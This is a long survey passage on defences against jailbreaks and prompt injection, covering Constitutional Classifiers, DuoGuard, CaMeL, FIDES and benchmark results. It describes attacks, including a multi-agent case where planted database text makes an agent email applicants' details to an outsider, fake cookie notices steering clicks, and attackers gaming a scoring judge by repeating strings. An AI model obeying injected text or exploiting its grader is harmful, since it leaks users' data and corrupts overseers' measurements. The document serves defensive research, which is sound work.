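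The figures people quote for the 2025 classifiers come from two systems. Human red-teamers attacked one of them, a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A guard that refuses so much will stop many attacks, so this result doesn't show how well the method works at a threshold customers would accept.

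The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and a policy limited to chemical weapons. In Anthropic's test with about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, describes as not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the target model.

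This system was practical to use, but the evidence that it worked came from automated attacks. Anthropic then ran a week-long public demo on chemical weapons, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and one entry achieved a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the demo, and it points out that in normal service it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them. Participants also had an automated grader that told them when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have.

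### The 2026 successor

The older system had one classifier for the input and another for the output. An attacker could get past them by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by getting the target model to reply in a code that made sense only when read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the request.

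Such disguises also make the target model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. A guard that forces attackers to use a disguise can therefore make a successful attack less useful to them. The drop varied a lot between the two attacks, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce capability less.

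The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team added a lightweight first stage that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be cruder and more sensitive.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. As the target model writes, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The probe calculates a harm score as a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights. Because the target has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate guard.

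Training a probe on unfinished replies is difficult because a harmful reply can open harmlessly. If two replies share a harmless first paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, training every token towards the label of the complete reply would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. The team therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, which lets it score the opening as harmless. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

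When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines its score with that of the larger classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier did better together than either did alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. The work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on role confusion gives some reason for caution, since they found that the style of a text could change how a model internally represented the text's source.

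Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack method got substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
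| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and credible. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is weaker because it depends on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the older pair, testers would be expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. That calculation assumes attempts are independent, which they aren't, and the questions, payments and protected models also changed between tests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants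 in the two-stage version's paid programme also found none, but experts outside the programme later found some with the help of automated tools.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 paper, which came from a small sample and a different policy. Compared with the older pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. All these rates are low enough for a public product. But they come from a guard against a few kinds of weapons information, so they don't show how often a detector would wrongly block ordinary email.

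### Using red and blue models to build guards

The attacker in these pipelines can train or improve the guard instead of the target. DuoGuard, which Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, is a guard with half a billion parameters that learns from a much larger red model, the generator. The generator takes a labelled example, such as a harmful request in English, and rewrites it in English, French, German or Spanish while trying to keep its label true. It learns to prefer rewrites that the guard labels wrongly. The developers add those mistakes to the training data and train the guard again from the start. In mathematical form, the contest is

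min_C max_G E[ −log C(y | x) ] − β · KL(G, G₀)

The generator G writes the text x, and C(y | x) is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label y. The first term is large when the guard is wrong, so the generator is trained to raise it and the guard to lower it. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the generator for moving too far from its starting version G₀. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium and that, with a suitable β, repeated updates approach it. The proof covers idealised updates, but the practical method trains finite models on a limited number of samples.

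The guard model DuoGuard averaged an F1 score of 74.9 across six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only when a guard catches most harmful text and most of its alarms are correct. DuoGuard was also faster, taking 16 milliseconds per input compared with Llama Guard's 59. Much of its lead in F1 comes from one benchmark of toxic text, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and Llama Guard 48.5. Without that benchmark, the averages are about 72 and 66, and Llama Guard scored higher on two of the remaining five.

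The training data seems to matter more than the choice of base model. When Deng and colleagues trained the base model of the smallest Llama Guard 3 on DuoGuard's data, it averaged 75.7 in English, compared with 45.2 for Llama Guard itself. That data includes about two million existing examples as well as the generator's additions, so the improvement can't all be due to the contest. The generator helped most in languages with little existing data, especially German and Spanish. The tests cover harmful content and have little bearing on prompt injection.

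In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an attacker model to look for jailbreaks that get past a guard. Another model studies the successful ones and writes more general rules for the guard to follow. The pipeline checks the new rules against harmless prompts before the attacker tries again. The method involves no training, so a developer can use it with a rented model. Using public prices, the team estimates that the most expensive of the four rounds cost $4.31.

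The paper measures defence success as the share of cases in which the attacker fails, and reports rates of 90% on one task and 45% on another. The 90% is for a software repair task, in which one agent attacked ten selected vulnerabilities in a pharmacy management program and another edited the code to fix them. After five rounds, nine of the ten attacks failed and the program still worked. Agents that tried to repair the program without an attacker's reports often broke it, causing service failures in up to 60% of cases. The reports gave the location of each fault, so the repairing agent made fewer damaging changes.

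The 45% figure is for the guard, whose attacker could revise a jailbreak up to 30 times for each harmful request and still succeeded on 55% of requests in the last round. A programmer can fix a particular software fault and rerun the attack to confirm that it no longer works, but a harmful request can take endless forms, and a rule that blocks one may miss the next. The scoring also differed, since the software task combined attack attempts with a test that the service still ran, while a judge model scored the jailbreaks. The two percentages therefore shouldn't be read as measuring the same ability.

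The guard improved. The attacker always got through in the first rounds, and the average number of tries needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to about 11. False positives stayed near zero, but they were measured only on harmless prompts that a model had written for the pipeline's own checks. On two fixed collections of jailbreak prompts, the final guard blocked 99% and 100%. The initial version had already blocked 96% of the first collection, so that test left little room for improvement. The 45% figure is more useful for anyone expecting a persistent attacker.

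### A pipeline made of several guards

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) proposes two arrangements. In one, the target model writes an answer and a guard checks it before the user sees it. In the other, a coordinator model reads the request first, refuses it if it looks like an attack, and otherwise sends it to the target. The full system uses both, so the guard can catch attacks that the coordinator missed.

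They report that their defences reduced the attack success rate from 27.5% (55 of 200 runs) to 0% (none of 200). The test set held 55 attacks in eight categories, including direct orders to ignore the developer's rules, attempts to extract data and disguised commands. The team repeated these for a total of 400 runs, half with the defences switched off, on applications using two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B.

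A perfect score on this test is weak evidence for the design. A simple filter built from patterns in the same attack collection also had a 0% attack success rate, so the test doesn't show whether several cooperating models work better than a list of known phrases. Hossain and colleagues say that their pipelines still handled harmless requests properly, but they report no false positive rate, and a guard that blocked everything would have had the same attack success rate. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers, indirect injection and multi-turn attacks need further study. Indirect injection is the main threat to the mail assistant.

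### When attacks are rare

False positives matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a guard screens a million documents, and ten of them contain injections. The guard detects 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents.

True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

The guard finds practically every injection, yet only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Raising detection to 100% would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the harmless documents. A false positive rate of 0.05%, equal to the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, would still produce 500 false alarms alongside the ten real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. The share of real alarms also rises when attacks are more common. If 10,000 of the million documents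 contained injections, about half of the original guard's alarms would be real.

If the system deletes every flagged document, it loses 10,000 harmless ones to stop ten attacks, and some users won't get their work done. Having a person review the flagged documents instead would take about 167 hours at one minute each. A bank might accept that to protect large payments, but nobody would do it for a personal inbox. The reviewers would also see about a thousand harmless documents for each dangerous one, and the Claude Code test showed that people can be unreliable at this kind of checking.

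A second guard can filter out most of the first guard's false alarms. If it also caught 99% of injections and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, and its errors were independent of the first guard's, about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the ten real ones. Anthropic's final system also screens in two stages. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Refusing all of that traffic would be intolerable, but the system as a whole refuses only 0.05%.

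An alarm can also trigger a milder response than blocking. The mail assistant could still summarise a flagged email but lose its permission to send messages until it has finished that task. This would slightly inconvenience the user for 10,000 harmless documents, and it would prevent the assistant from sending out the stolen file for nearly all of the ten dangerous ones. An injection that the guard missed would still reach an assistant with full permission to send.

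## The case for leaving the final decision to deterministic code

Whenever the mail assistant opens an email from outside, fixed code could remove the assistant's permission to send mail, whether or not a guard flags the email. The code checks only where the text came from, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Supporters of this approach argue that an attacker's text can influence any model that reads it, including a guard model. Code that compares an address with a list of approved addresses doesn't have this weakness, because the wording of an email can't change the result. Models can therefore plan, read and summarise, but deterministic code should decide whether an action goes ahead.

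Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99% of injections earns "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If the usual defences against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, he adds, attackers would break into systems within moments.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

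Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two models and an ordinary program. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, such as one that sends mail. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, called the controller, carries out actions and passes material between the models. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

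1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

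An email with instructions to forward private files may take over the quarantined model, but that model can only write text, and the privileged model never receives the instructions. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of labels, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". The controller can then check that the answer is one of those labels and pass it to the privileged model.

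Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The pattern also had a flaw that he hadn't noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans to send the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds. Someone who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

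### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to fix it. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". In computer security, a capability is a tag that determines what a program may do with something. Willison describes the system in steps like these:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python. It does this before the system opens any untrusted text.
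2. A custom interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their restrictions, so an address taken from a stranger's email remains untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

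The models can propose a tool call, but the interpreter, which is deterministic code, approves or rejects it. The quarantined model has an easier task than the planning model, so it can be small enough to run on the user's computer. If it runs there, the company that supplies the planning model never sees the user's mail.

### The mail assistant with a policy

For a request to summarise the morning's messages, the privileged model might write this program:

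```
messages = get_messages(today)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

A stranger's email containing an instruction to forward private files might distort the summary, but the program has no code that sends mail and the email can't add any, so the attack fails even without a policy to block it.

A policy becomes necessary when the user does want to send something. Suppose the file is a tax return that only the user and their accountant may read. The developer could write this policy for the sending tool:

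```
before send_email(recipient, attachment):
    if recipient came only from the user's request: allow
    if recipient is in readers(attachment): allow
    otherwise: block
```

The user writes, "Send my tax return to my accountant. Her address is in this morning's email." A stranger posing as the accountant emailed the user that morning, and the quarantined model extracts the stranger's address. The first rule doesn't allow the email to be sent because the address came from the inbox. The second rule doesn't allow it either because the stranger isn't one of the file's permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the email. If the quarantined model had extracted the accountant's real address, the second rule would have allowed the email because she is a permitted reader.

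Now suppose the user writes, "Forward my tax return to sam@example.com." Sam isn't a permitted reader, but the first rule allows the call because the address came from the user's request. Both requests would send a private file to an outsider. The interpreter can distinguish them because it records where each address came from, while a guard that saw only the outgoing email would lack that information.

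### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity: the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the security policy on every tool call. In the mail example, control-flow integrity stops a stranger from adding an email to the plan, and the policy stops a stranger from redirecting an email the user asked for.

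The guarantee assumes that the attacker can control outside data, such as emails and web pages, but not the user's messages, the planning model or the tools. It also assumes that the data is labeled correctly, the policy expresses what the user wants, and the interpreter has no bugs that matter. Even then, the guarantee covers attacks and not ordinary mistakes, so a planner that misunderstands the request can still send the wrong file to the intended recipient.

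### FIDES and information-flow control

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Information-flow control is an established security technique that labels data and restricts where it can go. FIDES gives each item an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines x and y to produce z, the labels combine too:

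readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it, and all its details, came from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second policy limits the damage from an injection but can't prevent one by itself, because an attacker could still trigger an unwanted email to a permitted recipient.

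CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start, whereas FIDES plans one action at a time and can react to what it finds. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's pattern, but the planner may open one. Opening one makes the planner's context untrusted, and the first policy blocks consequential actions from then on. The planner can instead have the quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text in a narrow format. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of influence, so a developer may decide to let the agent act on it.

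The formal guarantee for confidentiality is explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data never flows directly to a place outsiders can see. It doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an assistant books a clinic appointment only when a test result is bad, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the result. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but found it too restrictive, because the agent would lose almost every publicly visible action once it had read anything private. Their model also doesn't account for clues from timing or the size of network messages.

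### Simpler restrictions

Developers can also limit what an agent can do, without tracking every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, as quoted by Conffab, argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while both agents and defences depend on current language models. The paper instead proposes patterns that restrict an agent to certain kinds of task. A mail assistant designed along these lines might only be able to archive, flag or draft messages, so an injection could at worst misfile a message or spoil a draft.

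Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check a design. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- processing untrustworthy input
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. The mail assistant has all three, and Meta suggests several ways to remove one. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

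The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than CaMeL but coarser, because it is based on what the agent can do in a session and not on where each value came from. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

Ordinary access and network controls provide another layer. NVIDIA's red team spent six months attacking AI agents and routinely bypassed written instructions and model-based checks. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* therefore recommends deterministic controls first. An agent should respond only to authorised users and have no more permissions than the user it is working for. The operating system should stop it from writing files where other programs might run them. The network should block every outgoing connection except those the task needs, and passwords and access keys should stay in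 a separate system that the agent can't read.

The red team's experience also shows why one control isn't enough. Network restrictions slowed the testers and stopped them from sending stolen data out directly, but some agents could still read secrets in their own environment, and the testers got those agents to reveal the secrets in the chat.

These controls can't distinguish between the two tax-return emails, since the assistant uses the same account and permissions for both. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that credentials may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take there. CaMeL and FIDES address this by recording who asked for what.

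### The cost in completed tasks and computing

Researchers usually measure these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as a set of simulated environments for office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. The benchmark combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals into more than 900 test cases, and it places each injection where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Programmed checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

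Strict policies can make an agent less useful. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo, citing the original CaMeL and FIDES papers. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the benchmark. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, FIDES still hid untrusted text from the planner but let some injections through. Hiding the text reduced task completion by 6.3% even without the checks.

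Newer results suggest that CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. The team therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

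They also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each model. The last column shows their extended version of CaMeL, which protects messages between agents.

| Attack success rate | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
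| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL greatly improved security for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this test adding it reduced usefulness without improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result, because AgentDojo's attacks are static and stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale red-teaming. Their experiments also used CaMeL without any security policies, so the results show the effect of control-flow integrity alone. Adding policies could further reduce the number of completed tasks.

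Other 2026 tests also support this approach. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares AgentDojo's fixed attacks with newly generated ones. Attack success rates were mostly below 3% against CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time and the generated ones 34.7%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces policies on an agent's tool calls. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the original attacks. That test was small, preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and it didn't include CaMeL.

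The amount of computation these defenses need depends on how often the planner runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES calls its planner again at every step with the full history, while CaMeL's planner writes the program once. These figures come from long computer tasks, so the difference may be smaller for short jobs like sending an email.

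### Fewer requests for approval

When a policy doesn't allow an action, the system can ask the user to approve it, but users soon tire of these requests. Willison predicted in 2023 that they would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and most people in the Claude Code test let a dangerous command through.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that deterministic checks reduce the number of these approval requests. Many products already ask before any consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs to ask only when it can't show that the action is safe. They also argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much strict policies reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Those studies compared a protected agent that received no approvals with an unprotected agent that could act freely. If the unprotected agent also needed approval for consequential actions and received none, it couldn't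 take any of them.

The measurements used AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. PRUDENTIA, the paper's own agent, builds on FIDES but also gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed for all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
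| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

The first two agents completed the same share of tasks overall, so the labels eliminated the need for about a third of the approvals without making the agent less useful.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort, but if the user overlooks an injection in the email, the agent treats the attacker's text as trusted and can carry out its instructions without asking again. The experiments measured how often the system asks for approval, but they assumed that a human would stop every harmful action and did not test how well people make these decisions.

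### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

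The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into the instruction it wrote for the messaging agent. Each agent treats whoever calls it as its user, so the messaging agent's planner read the attacker's text as part of a trusted request. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

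The extended version of CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the summary must be passed as data that the next planner can't read. This blocked the few attacks that had still succeeded in the team's tests. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

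### Problems that fixed rules leave open

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must specify and maintain the policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can. He has worked in application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

The short policy for the tax return contains a mistake of this kind. Suppose the user types Priya's address and asks the assistant to send her "the document she asked for". The quarantined model gets the document's name from Priya's email. If a criminal has taken over her account and asked for the tax return, the first rule allows the email because the user supplied the address. The rule should also have checked who chose the file.

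General policies can prevent some of these mistakes. FIDES would block this email under both of its basic policies, because an untrusted message determined the attachment and Priya isn't a permitted reader. Kolluri and colleagues say these two policies are enough for most practical situations, so developers could include them as defaults. An organisation would still have to label its data accurately.

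Open-ended tasks cause a different problem. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on today's to-do list, the planner can't choose tools until it reads the list, and someone else may have written some of the items. CaMeL can't build its plan from that text. FIDES can read the list, but it must then ask the user to approve any consequential action.

Planners can sometimes get around this by preparing for many possibilities. Foerster and colleagues had CaMeL's planner write complete plans for computer tasks without seeing the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of alternatives the agent never used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent solved 31 of 109 tasks on its first attempt and 62 when given five attempts. The paper's claim that CaMeL retained up to 57%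 of a frontier model's performance is based on the five-attempt figure.

False content can also mislead an agent that never takes a forbidden action. For example, a computer-use plan might include a step to close any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open the attacker's website. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps already in the plan. Policies are hard to apply here because a click could close a window or buy a product. The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check each click, but attacks got past both defenses.

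The mail assistant has the same weakness. A fraudulent email might give a new phone number for the user's bank, and the assistant could repeat it in its summary. The assistant would have sent nothing and broken no policy, but the user might call the fraudster. CaMeL still makes attacks harder, because the attacker can only use actions already in the plan. An attack that needs several false readings in a row is harder than one that needs a single click.

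A deterministic arbiter can't stop most jailbreaks because they involve no harmful action for it to block. When a user gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the harm is in the answer, and the only action is showing it to the user. Fixed code can search for a known string, but it can't reliably decide whether a paragraph on chemistry is dangerous. Kolluri and colleagues accordingly place jailbreaks outside the scope of their defence, along with direct injection and malicious tool descriptions. Developers who want to stop jailbreaks still have to train the target model or put guard models around it.

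### Use in products

Google and Microsoft have published code for CaMeL and FIDES, but it is unclear whether any widely used agent has adopted either design. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent relied on people to confirm consequential actions. Copilot's chat assistant in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, could use read-only tools by itself but had to ask before using others. A fixed rule determined when Copilot asked, but the user made the final decision, without a record of whether the action stemmed from their own request or from a web page.

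## Who decides whether an attack succeeded: model judges and programmed checks

Fixed code can also decide whether an attack succeeded after a test round ends. Developers use the verdicts to calculate the attack success rate they report. In training, the verdicts also serve as the reward, so the attacker and the defender both learn to produce whatever scores highly.

A mistake by the arbiter does more damage in training, because a model that happens to exploit it is rewarded and learns to do so again. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a method that trains a model to resist injections. Their attacker wrote both the prompt and the phrase it wanted the model to output, and its score depended on how likely the model was to write that phrase. Because language models tend to echo repeated text, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but showed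 nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked all its attacks by hand for ones that exploited the scoring.

MART had a related problem, since the reward model that guided its training reported a larger fall in unsafe answers than human raters did.

### Which arbiter suits which goal

A tester can use code, a judge model or a person to decide whether an attack succeeded. Judge models usually follow a rubric, a written scoring guide. The attacker's goal determines how much a programmed check can decide.

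| Attacker's goal | What code can check | What code may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a secret | Whether the exact string appears in the output | A secret that the model encodes, paraphrases or reveals piece by piece |
| Send a file or delete a folder | Whether the assistant called the tool, and with which recipient or folder | Whether the user had asked for the same thing |
| Break a developer's rule on format or wording | Whether the output fits the rule | Cases that the rule's author didn't foresee |
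| Put a false claim into a summary | Whether a known phrase appears | The same claim in other words |
| Get instructions for a weapon | Little beyond known strings | Whether the instructions would help anyone |

Most injections try to cause something that code can detect. In OpenAI's exercises on direct injection, for example, code can check text replacements, the structure of an answer, and whether a PIN stayed secret. Some exercises add rules that a language model has to grade. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues use a rubric that measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer, so the score depends on what the reply means.

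In one exercise, GPT-Red worked out a PIN by narrowing down the possibilities. Code that only looks for the PIN in the defender's replies could miss this kind of leak, but comparing the PIN with the attacker's final answer would catch it.

Human review works for any of these goals, but only for a small number of attempts. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a method in which four experts score each text independently, and the jailbreak counts as successful if all four judge the text harmful. The survey rates this method as accurate but too expensive for large evaluations. Human review would also be unworkable as a reward for a model that makes thousands of attempts.

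In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the answer a tester wants as an ideal ruling, such as an expert's decision on whether a reply breaks company policy. Testers rarely have such a ruling for every reply, so they use a model judge or a program instead, and even a precise one can measure the wrong thing. The paper's example is a rule that treats any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable. Code could apply that rule perfectly, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

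### How ACEA separates the guard's work from the target's

ACEA, the testing platform from September 2026, has participants declare before the contest what the attacker wants and what counts as success. Some attackers want stored data, while others want the assistant to exceed its authority or break a business rule. If the platform recognised only leaks, it would score an attacker that achieved another goal as a failure. Training on those scores would then push the attacker towards leaks, even when nobody had chosen them as its goal.

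The attacker's declaration can include markers that code checks for to decide whether the attack succeeded, and ACEA stores any match so that someone can audit the verdict later. When the marker check can't decide a round, a judge model scores it against the attacker's declared objective, or the operator's if the attacker declared none.

Canary secrets are the clearest markers because they distinguish a real leak from an invented account number. In ACEA, each canary is also labeled by the kind of material it is, so the judge doesn't have to rely on whether a string looks confidential.

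An attacker can fail at its objective while the target leaks something else. An early version of ACEA had no category for this, and it counted these rounds so inconsistently that the score for one thirty-round contest added up to 27. The error was in the bookkeeping code, so a more reliable judge would not have prevented it. Shen and colleagues now grade these rounds as partial and report the unplanned leak separately.

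ACEA also records whether each round ended with the guard blocking the attack, the guard altering the reply, the target refusing without the guard's help, or the attack succeeding. It then calculates two rates.

defence rate = (rounds in which the attacker obtained nothing) / (all rounds)

attributed defence rate = (rounds in which the guard blocked or filtered something) / (all rounds)

In the thirty-round run with a minimal guard, the target refused every attack unaided, so the defence rate was 1.000 and the attributed defence rate was 0.000. A developer who saw only the first figure would credit the guard for the target's refusals. A second run with a different target gave the same result. In a separate test, a guard from another developer blocked all six attacks it faced, and both rates were 1.000.

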